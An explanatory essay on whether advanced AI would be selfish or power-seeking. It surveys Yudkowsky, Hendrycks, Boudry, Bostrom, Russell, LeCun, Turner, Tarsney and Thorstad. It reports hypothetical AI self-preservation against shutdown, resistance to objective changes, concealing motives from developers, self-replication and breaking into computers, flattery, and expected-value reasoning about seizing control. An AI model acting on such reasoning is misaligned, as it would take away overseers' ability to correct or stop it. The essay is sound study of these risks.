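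If the AI did hit back, it would do so as a means to its goals. An AI that controls traffic might retaliate to protect its memory, but would have no reason to continue if this started to delay the buses. A man who hits back may also gain from it, but he wants to do it whether or not he benefits.

The example depends on the AI starting from almost nothing, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a real one would have read thousands or millions of accounts of people hitting back. He wrote in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might hit back because it was copying human literature, but that it might equally try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the footnote fits them better than the main example does.

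### Instinct, pleasure and efficiency

People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would see how useful retaliation was and turn it into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He replied that the extra speed matters to humans but hardly matters to a computer. Neurons operate at about 200 steps per second, so a brain has time for very few steps in a row and needs its responses ready in advance. Evolution also had to rely on instinct, because the instinct to retaliate is older than general intelligence and genes can't store the reasons for retaliating. A two-gigahertz processor takes ten million steps in the time a neuron takes one. An AI running on one could reconsider whether to retaliate each time, and Yudkowsky guessed that an instinct would make its response between 0.01 and 1 percent faster.

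The disadvantage of making retaliation an instinct is that the AI would retaliate even when doing so caused harm. Saving a millisecond on each of a thousand punches would save one second, and the harm from a single punch thrown at the wrong person could far outweigh that gain. An AI that judged the change by its present goals would therefore keep retaliation as an instrumental goal. This is a good answer if the AI chooses its own design, but a weaker one if the design comes from a training process that rewards fast responses and never tests the situations in which they go wrong.

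Others objected that any rational mind will maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain. Yudkowsky answered that pleasure and pain make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, and that pain also warns of damage. An AI could do both jobs by reasoning, without feeling pain. If it gets distracted while crossing a room and slips on a banana peel, it can conclude that it should pay more attention to whichever part of it was prompting it to look at the floor. If it breaks a toe, it can keep its weight off the toe because a worse fracture would stop it from crossing other rooms.

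A subtler version of the argument holds that a mind's signal of success will become its real goal, so an AI that counts the goals it has achieved would care only about the counter. Yudkowsky pointed out that, by the same logic, it would care only about its *belief* about the counter, then about whatever indicated that belief, and so on with no obvious end. Also, an AI that wanted to cure diseases and foresaw a future with a gigantic counter and no cures would regard that future as a malfunction. He showed that a mind need not pursue its own success signal, but a particular mind still could. Three years later he warned about an AI built around a reward button. Such an AI wouldn't be selfish in the way a person is, but it might defend the button as fiercely as a selfish person defends their own interests.

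Capitalist societies have done much better than communist ones, so some thinkers expected a community of selfish AIs to outcompete a community of friendly AIs with shared goals. Yudkowsky thought this mistook a remedy for selfishness for evidence that selfishness is an advantage. He argued that planned economies failed partly because people had self-centred goals that they were not supposed to have. In his view, trade works so well among humans because it gets selfish creatures to help one another, and evolution had no other way to make them cooperate.

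Suppose two AIs both want to cure malaria, and one makes better use of computers than the other. The less able AI can hand over its computers. If both were selfish, they would have to agree on a price, and each would have to worry about being cheated. If bargaining produced better results, the friendly AIs could bargain too, so they can do everything the selfish ones can and more.

This shows that a group of friendly AIs can be at least as efficient as a group of selfish ones. It doesn't show what would happen if a selfish AI joined the friendly group, accepted the others' computers and used them to copy itself. Natural selection favors the members that leave the most copies, even if they make the whole group worse off.

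### Selfish "like a bacterium"

In Yudkowsky's view, even people who were sure that selfish AIs would perform better should accept the lower performance and build friendly ones. Human selfishness has limits, because people also have other instincts and because anyone who threatened the whole tribe tended to do badly. The people who proposed selfish AIs wanted to make the AI's own value its only final goal, without reproducing those limits. This would make the AI selfish "like a bacterium".

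A selfish man who could double his wealth by poisoning a city's water would probably be held back by pity, shame or fear of his neighbours, or would at least notice that the plan was monstrous. A bacterium multiplies as long as it has food. A highly intelligent AI with the bacterium's goal would understand the man's objections, but they wouldn't stop it. Yudkowsky doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists understood human selfishness well enough to copy it with its limits intact. He also thought it would be much easier to make a selfless AI selfish later than the reverse, so it made sense to start with a selfless one.

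But an AI without selfishness isn't necessarily kind, because if spite is too complicated to appear in a program by chance, so are pity and friendship. Yudkowsky accepted this, though he expected almost any intelligent AI to cooperate with people while they were roughly its equals and could help or hurt it. Humans evolved a loyalty that lasts after cooperation stops benefiting them, but he didn't expect an AI to have it unless programmers put it there. Without that loyalty, an AI free of malice would still be indifferent to people, and it might protect itself as a means to its other goals.

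Somebody might still build an AI by evolution. Yudkowsky didn't plan to, and he thought that directed evolution, in which programmers choose the tests, would differ greatly from natural evolution. If the programmers began with a friendly AI and copied whichever variants did best on tests of reasoning, selfishness might never appear. A friendly AI would already be trying its hardest, because it would know that doing well helped people, so selfishness wouldn't raise its score.

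Yudkowsky argued that directed evolution wouldn't make an AI selfish, but he conceded that friendliness might not survive it. If goals could mutate, selection for efficiency might remove the reasoning that connected each test to people's welfare, since an AI that simply wants to solve the problem takes fewer steps to get started. He expected this to produce an AI whose final goal was to solve whatever problem it was given. Such an AI wouldn't be selfish, but it would have the same defect as the traffic controller that runs over pedestrians.

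### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks evolution will shape AI whether or not anyone chooses to use it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competition among companies and armed forces is a form of natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

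Hendrycks relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AIs to meet all three. Different users will want different systems. Developers base new systems on old ones, and they reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch. Customers and rival companies adopt or imitate the systems that work best. These conditions don't require DNA, and he pointed out that web browsers have evolved in much the same way, with even Microsoft adopting the technology behind Google's Chrome for its own browser.

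In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may obey the law nearly all the time. But it has more options, so it will sometimes make money where the first one can't, and other companies will copy it. This competitive pressure could act quickly, because millions or billions of AI generations might pass within a human lifetime.

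Hendrycks appealed to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When every copy is exact, it reduces to:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of all AIs break the law when they can get away with it, and that lawbreakers leave 1.1 copies each on average while law-abiding AIs leave 1. If z is 1 for lawbreakers and 0 for the others, the covariance is 0.025 and w̄ is 1.05, so the share of lawbreakers rises by about 2.4 percentage points in one generation, to 52.4 percent. Even if no company wants this to happen, the share reaches 72 percent after ten generations and 99 percent after fifty.

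Hendrycks's conclusion contradicts Yudkowsky's less than it first appears to, because they use "selfish" differently. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual wants. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody unemployed is often behaving selfishly in this sense. Yudkowsky was talking about what a mind's goals refer to. An AI that loved humanity and was so good at its work that everyone copied it might count as selfish by Hendrycks's definition and entirely selfless by Yudkowsky's.

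The difference matters because selfishness in Hendrycks's sense is easier to establish and less alarming. Lions kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which shows that selection can favour terrible behaviour without any malice. But to conclude that AIs will deceive people and seize power, one has to show that this behaviour gets an AI copied, and that depends on who does the copying.

### Wolves and dogs

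In their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeding has often produced meek and obedient animals, because people tend to kill, or at least not breed, dogs that attack them.

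Biologists usually define domestication by human control of reproduction. By this standard, dogs are domesticated, but most cats are only partly so because they roam and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated because people decide which ones to build, release and discontinue. GPT-5 exists because people developed it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

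They also list ways AI development is less like biological evolution than Hendrycks suggests. Engineers partly understand what a change will do, so they can make large, deliberate leaps. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. These differences weaken the analogy, but their argument depends mainly on guided selection.

In the lawbreaking example, suppose developers catch and delete 20 percent of the lawbreakers in each generation before anyone copies them. The lawbreakers then leave an average of 0.88 copies each instead of 1.1, and their share falls from half to 22 percent in ten generations. The covariance is now negative, so lawbreaking declines under the same equation by which it previously spread. If the developers catch only 5 percent, however, lawbreakers still leave 1.045 copies each, and their share rises to 61 percent. With these numbers,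 domestication succeeds if developers catch more than about 9 percent of lawbreakers in each generation.

An AI that understood how its makers were judging it might hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is correct for deliberate deception, but selection can also favour concealment that nobody intends. If the 5 percent that the developers catch are the clumsiest lawbreakers, the survivors will be harder to catch, just as bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without planning to. Boudry and Friederich reply that this trend would have to continue for many generations without the developers noticing and responding, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The outcome depends heavily on how often developers catch such behaviour, which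 neither side has measured.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular account of the same argument, Boudry (2025) adds that competition often makes products safer. Airlines compete intensely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition must reward recklessness. The comparison applies less well to an AI that breaks the law without getting caught, because customers can't avoid a product over harms they don't know about.

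A domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous, because breeders select for the traits they want, and those traits may not be good for anyone else. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs for aggression, and that an army could similarly select AIs for how well they kill.

Boudry also observes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed an animal's wish to stay alive. Cattle and pigs still fight hard if people don't stun them before slaughter. If Yudkowsky was right, AI has an advantage here because, unlike dogs and cattle, it has no wild ancestors whose instincts its makers would have to breed out, though human writing may be the closest thing it has to one.

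### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's reasons for thinking that AIs would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. Such AIs would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. They might still plan their own development, so selection would not be entirely blind, but that would not reassure people who disliked the plan. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry points out that things that evolve are hard to get rid of. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

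In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an exchange about how near this is. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels write that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind was.

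In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, their makers can judge them only by how they behave, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare, catastrophic failures. If a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on ten thousand tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. *Reply to Boudry* also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into computers to copy themselves. It doesn't claim that evolution produced this behaviour, only that the behaviour could allow evolution to begin.

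In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge AIs by their behaviour, but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. Breeders' mistakes did limited harm, however, because a dangerous dog could injure only a limited number of people. Boudry also denies that a language model that deceives its users does so for its own benefit. A moth whose wings imitate something else does not know what it is doing, but the genes for those wings spread because the imitation works. By contrast, he argues, once a company has released a language model, nothing about its future copies depends on whether it fools anyone.

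This is a good reason not to assume that every false statement a chatbot makes reflects the kind of interest a moth has. It is less convincing for a line of models, because a company that sees customers prefer a flattering model may well train the next one to flatter too. Flattery would then spread because it works, even though no individual model gains from it. Despite his doubts about the timing, Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

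### Evolved care and maternal instincts

Evolution produced care as well as selfishness. Parents risk their lives for their children, and bees die defending the hive. Humans also have what Yudkowsky called perseverant friendship, which lasts even when it no longer benefits them. He suggested that it evolved partly because people can't always tell which friends they will need later, and partly because everyone prefers a friend who won't leave when things go badly. Friends don't need to calculate any of this, and their affection is genuine.

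In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI a form of evolved care. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should build in something like maternal instincts, so that AIs would still care about people after becoming more intelligent than humans. He said a baby's influence over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

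The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby has little agency. It can wake its mother at night, but it can't decide where the family lives or whether it needs a vaccination. If AI cared for humanity in the same way, people might be safe and well fed but have little say in anything important.

Maternal care also conflicts with the wish for an AI that people can switch off. Boudry thinks an AI should have no trace of self-preservation and never resist being shut down or reprogrammed. But a good mother would resist if her toddler tried to switch her off, for the toddler's sake. Developers would have to choose between the two, or find a form of care that included accepting people's decisions even when they were mistaken.

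The care that evolution produced doesn't extend to everyone either. A lioness looks after her own cubs, and some male lions kill a rival's cubs because the mother will then mate sooner and bear theirs. Maternal instincts can also attach to the wrong object, as when birds raise cuckoo chicks because the cuckoo's eggs look like their own. People would want an AI to care about all of humanity, recognize humans correctly, and keep doing both after the AI itself had changed beyond recognition, which is more than maternal instincts have ever had to do.

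Still, the history of dogs gives some support for trying to build care into an AI. Breeders produced animals that are often devoted to another species, without understanding how the devotion worked. But they started with wolves, which already cared for their pups and cooperated with their packs. An AI's makers would need another source of care, perhaps human examples, and a system can learn to imitate caring behavior without caring about anyone.

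## The view that a machine without evolved drives is no threat

Yudkowsky thought that a machine without evolved selfishness would also lack evolved kindness, so its makers would have to give it some reason to care about people. Other writers accept the same account of evolution but find it reassuring. They argue that the wish to dominate others comes from natural selection, so a machine that people design won't try to take over unless somebody builds that wish into it.

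The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them toward a goal, and that it doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". In their view, people expect clever machines to want power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave descendants. But evolution gave animals the goal of surviving, they argued, whereas people choose a machine's goals.

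Zador and LeCun cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. If intelligence caused the fighting, the females should fight too, so Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They took other dangers of AI seriously, including new weapons and lost jobs, but thought that even armies of superintelligent robots would remain under human command.

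The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Pinker argued that intelligence and dominance go together in humans because our ancestors competed for mates and scarce resources. He was replying to people who compare AI to the conquistadors, or to the humans who wiped out the dodo, and so assume that anything smarter than us will compete with us. He accepted the orthogonality thesis, which he considered a fancy name for David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. The thesis alarms Bostrom because it means intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but Pinker finds it reassuring because bad goals aren't guaranteed either.

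This is a good argument against the plot of *The Terminator*, which Yudkowsky had rejected for much the same reason. But it shows only that a machine need not want power for its own sake. The machine could still seek power as a means to another goal, just as a man who doesn't love money may take a second job to pay for his daughter's operation.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

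In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that systems able to improve themselves would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued against the natural assumption that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. By "drives" he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because failing to do so would get them into trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

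More recently, an article in Persuasion rejected the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals" and exterminate humanity. Omohundro's argument doesn't require AI systems to develop new goals like this, because a system can keep its original goal and work out what would help achieve it.

Self-preservation is the first of five things Bostrom listed that would help with a very wide range of final goals. A system whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to run. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's destroyed. The robot doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence, and it would have a reason to destroy itself if that were the only way to get the coffee delivered.

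Pinker offered two counterexamples: his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. But the phone doesn't make plans, and the bee gives up its life for the colony, as a system would if it valued its survival only as a means. The examples refute the claim that an intelligent system must always preserve itself, but Bostrom claimed only that it would value its survival to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions.

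Bostrom's list continues with keeping the same final goals, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, and then cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions. He heavily qualified the case for enhancement, because a system with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself, and thinking uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. But a system that could become the first superintelligence, and whose goals had no natural limit, would have an enormous amount to gain from becoming more intelligent.

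The fourth item is better technology, which lets a system achieve more of its goals with the same materials. Whether a technology is better depends on whose goals it is judged by. Mechanized looms made weaving more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them. A superintelligence with no rivals could ignore such opposition, and Bostrom expected it to perfect whatever technologies helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft.

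The last item is resources. People often accumulate wealth to gain status, but Bostrom argued that a machine with nobody to impress would still have reason to acquire more than a modest amount, because time, matter and energy can serve almost any goal once the technology is good enough. Even a system that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to defend it.

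A goal with an apparent limit may not prevent this either. Suppose a system's goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It might have miscounted, so it checks. It might have made a mistake in checking, so it builds more equipment and checks again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is worth having if the goal includes no penalty for using resources and the system has no better use for them. A designer might prevent this by making the goal penalize each extra machine slightly. The system would then stop checking once the gain from another check was smaller than the penalty for the machine it required.

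Bostrom noted that much of this changes when a system has powerful competitors. Acquiring resources might use up more than it brought in, or others might already own them. He also warned that knowing a system's convergent goals isn't enough to predict its actions. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits. If it could then calculate more by destroying humanity, Bostrom expected its behaviour to change at once, because people could threaten it and are made of matter it could use.

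### The exchange of 2019

When LeCun posted his and Zador's essay on Facebook, Russell replied with a simplified version of the coffee robot. The robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best strategy in this model is always to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

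Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, the human has a 1 percent chance of switching it off, and pressing the button has no downside. Leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, and pressing the button is worth 1. Zador objected that killing people is dangerous because others will retaliate. If pressing the button gives the robot a 5 percent chance of being destroyed before it delivers the coffee, pressing is worth only 0.95, so the robot leaves the human alone. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. Russell's example does establish his point that dangerous behaviour doesn't require dangerous emotions. But Zador's version adds the important point that the robot's restraint depends on its weakness. If the robot became strong enough to cut that 5 percent risk below 1 percent, it would press the button.

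LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligence and "ridiculously stupid" about its objectives. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to survive and people can turn it off. Designers would also add safeguards, as they put brakes in cars. In the example, a penalty of 100 for killing a person makes pressing the button worth −99. If the safeguards failed, people could change the objective. If that failed too, they could physically attack the machine or build a second one to stop it, which LeCun thought would win because specialized machines beat general ones.

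Russell doubted that anyone could list everything that needed protection. As he later told Pinker, nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful system will typically push whatever its objective omits to an extreme if this gains a little more of what the objective includes. Earlier in their debate, Pinker had objected that such scenarios assume a machine with one goal, whereas engineers give even a car more than one. Russell said this made no difference, because any number of goals can be combined into one ranking of possible futures, which can still leave things out.

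Pinker also expected engineers to test a system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error in the chip's arithmetic. Pinker answered that the complexity of the world, which makes such testing hard, would also make it hard for a system to outwit everyone. This is a reasonable doubt about how powerful a superintelligence could be, but it gives no reason to trust the goals of a powerful one.

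LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier. Russell took this as an admission that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. Both descriptions are accurate, because the company made the mistake that LeCun thought only stupid people would make with a superintelligence, and then corrected it in the way he expected. The system couldn't resist the change, so the case doesn't show what would happen with one that could.

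LeCun eventually suggested that they agreed on a good deal, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when it causes harm. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective that people "somehow" couldn't modify. Going by Bostrom's list, the machine itself might prevent the change, even if its designers had provided a way to make it. LeCun's answers for a machine that resisted depended on people, or another machine they could trust, being strong enough to overpower it.

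Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting a machine's values right, but that Russell wouldn't. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one. Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would solve the problem or restrict further development, but he thought this depended on discussing the dangers in advance.

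LeCun considered the argument premature. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (The Next Web, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*, 2019). He noted that developers trained almost every AI system in advance, and that it then did its task without regard to any objective. This objection has weakened because by 2025, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney noted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, developers could build a language model into an agent that turns a user's objective into a plan, carries it out and adjusts to the results.

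LeCun argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would also try to dominate others. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent animal can live without seeking power. But an orangutan can't work out how ruling a forest would help it in ten years, and it would gain little from ruling one. People can make such plans, and they have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil without any wish to dominate orangutans.

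### Three claims about power

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together claims of very different strength:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent systems would seek power.
- They would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

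Bostrom inferred from the usefulness of these things that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, most people who want some money or influence don't want to rule the world.

Bostrom's list makes a strong case that power is useful, and it gives a good reason to expect a system to seek power if it has one far-reaching goal and nothing else to weigh against it. If a system has many goals, the usefulness of power isn't enough reason to expect it to seek power, because doing so might conflict with something else it values.

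### What Turner and colleagues proved

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. As Thorstad explains, they modelled the world as a Markov decision process. An agent moves among a finite number of states and earns a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn future rewards from there:

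Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s now, leaves only future reward. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either shut down forever or enter a hall. It gets no reward in the hall, but from there it can settle permanently in room A or room B. Shutdown, A and B are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are six possible orders. The better room is worth 3 in four of the orders and 2 in the other two. The hall's power, meaning the average value of the best option available from it, is about 2.67, while the power of shutdown is 2. A sufficiently patient robot enters the hall in four of the six orders. With 99 rooms and 100 different values, it would shut down in 1 percent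 of the orders.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. This holds for every γ from 0 to just below 1 and every initial assumption about the rewards, provided that the agent can't reach either set of states by a different choice. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which a real system may not do.

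The theorems thus support the claim that keeping options open is useful for most goals, if "most" means most reshufflings of the rewards. An optimal agent does what is most useful for its goal, so within the model the theorems also support the claim that optimal agents will keep their options open for most goals. They don't show that such an agent will disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it.

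Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is the wrong behaviour to start from, because it would explain why people might struggle to stop a system already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try to.

He also shows that the result of the counting depends heavily on which states are available. Suppose designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the system can never leave. With 99 rooms outside and 901 states in Dreamland, all worth different amounts, the best state is in Dreamland in 90.1 percent of the possible rankings. A patient robot would therefore usually go there and stay. If this reasoning is sound, designers could easily make most systems harmless. But if it fails because an intelligent system would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to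 predict whether the system would avoid shutdown.

This objection is serious because the number of states in a model depends partly on how someone chose to describe the world. The objection doesn't affect Bostrom's argument about resources, since the amount of energy or computing hardware a system controls doesn't depend on that description. But Turner and colleagues' theorems are about options, not resources as such.

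### How to sample goals

The theorems also depend on treating a system's goals as if the values it assigns to outcomes had been shuffled. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If he adds blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings favour a crime, but this doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal. Similarly, the number of harmful goals an AI might have doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one of them.

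The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has examined what follows from assuming very little about what an AI wants. According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that three constraints on these assumptions leave few convergent goals. He finds some tendency to keep options open, but disempowering people could close options, for example by leaving the system with fewer others to interact with. He concludes that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about the system's nature and motives. As Tarsney reports, Gallow also warns against making it true by definition that power is useful, as it would be if "power" meant the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up.

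Gallow therefore accepts some instrumental convergence but doesn't count power-seeking as an example of it. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea. He assumes a system that chooses the course of action with the best expected result by its own goals, and he draws those goals at random under three conditions. The draw can't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any set of goals, and the system must care at least a little about which outcome occurs. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that the system earns rewards step by step.

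In his model, more power means a wider choice of "lotteries", or sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one path offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, a random system is more likely to take it. If the path widens the choice in every direction, the system is practically certain to take it, and will accept some risk to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a system that stays on can do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. Free information fits too, since the system can always ignore it.

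In real choices, a system usually gains some options by giving up others, and then power may not predict what it will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the system rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the other nine at about 8.3 percent each. A system that would be happy with nine of the ten prefers to rule out the bad one, which makes a good result certain rather than 91.7 percent likely. A system that wants only one of the ten prefers to raise its chance to 25 percent, since the first path would give it only 11.1 percent. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict what a random system would choose in every such case.

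The problem largely disappears when a system could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Whatever the system wants, having that power is close to the best position it could be in. But it still has to consider what it might lose by trying. Suppose its best possible outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt to take control would lead to the worst. If carrying on as usual is worth 0.5, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent, but if carrying on is worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 percent. A system that already gets most of what it wants might therefore leave people in charge even if it could probably defeat them.

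Tarsney accepts this limit and expects his result to predict little in a world of many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power. It predicts most about a superintelligence with no equal, the case that worried Bostrom. Tarsney infers from the usefulness of power that such a system would actually tend to seek it, as long as the system maximizes expected value and people know nothing about its goals.

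In his sense of power, one person's power need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. A system whose goal was to cover the Earth with computers would presumably be in a contest with everyone who wanted to keep farming it.

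### Whether the system would seek enough power for catastrophe

The usual argument for catastrophe is that developers will build misaligned systems, which will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks this relies on a vague idea of misalignment. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe deliberately, a system would have to care so little about humanity losing control, or so much about something else, that it found that loss acceptable.

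Thorstad doubts that developers would make such a large mistake. Russell's book *Human Compatible* describes a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more experiments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with this goal and to say whether it would consider doing the same. It replied that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

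The answer shows that a language model can recognize a disastrous reading of an instruction, which the systems in the older stories could not do. But a system can give the right answer without having the values behind it, as MIRI warns about ethics tests.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail to establish it, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it won't happen. How reassuring this is depends on who has the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that governments' great concern calls for an equally strong argument. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, but remarks that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad also tests a claim about a wide range of systems, though a single system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

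Tarsney leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals that resemble randomly chosen ones, since training might reliably make them averse to power or friendly to people. Thorstad is more confident. He believes even a superintelligence with imperfect training and a far from perfect capacity for moral learning would reliably conclude that it should shut itself down rather than disempower humanity. But it could reach that conclusion and keep running, unless it also wanted to do what it had concluded was right.

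## The view that greater intelligence brings better values

Thorstad's trust in a superintelligence's moral learning belongs to an old tradition. Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. David Hume thought that reasoning alone doesn't lead anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Kant was right, a system might become good just by becoming intelligent enough, and its designers' choice of goals would matter much less.

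### From reasoning to morality

Kant's argument depends on reasons being general. A man who needs money can get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. But this works only because most people keep their promises, and if everyone in his position lied, nobody would lend. So he can't consistently want everyone to do what he is doing. Kant considered this a failure of reason as well as a wrong done to the lender. A superintelligence that lied to its makers about its plans would fail in the same way, so better reasoning should make it honest.

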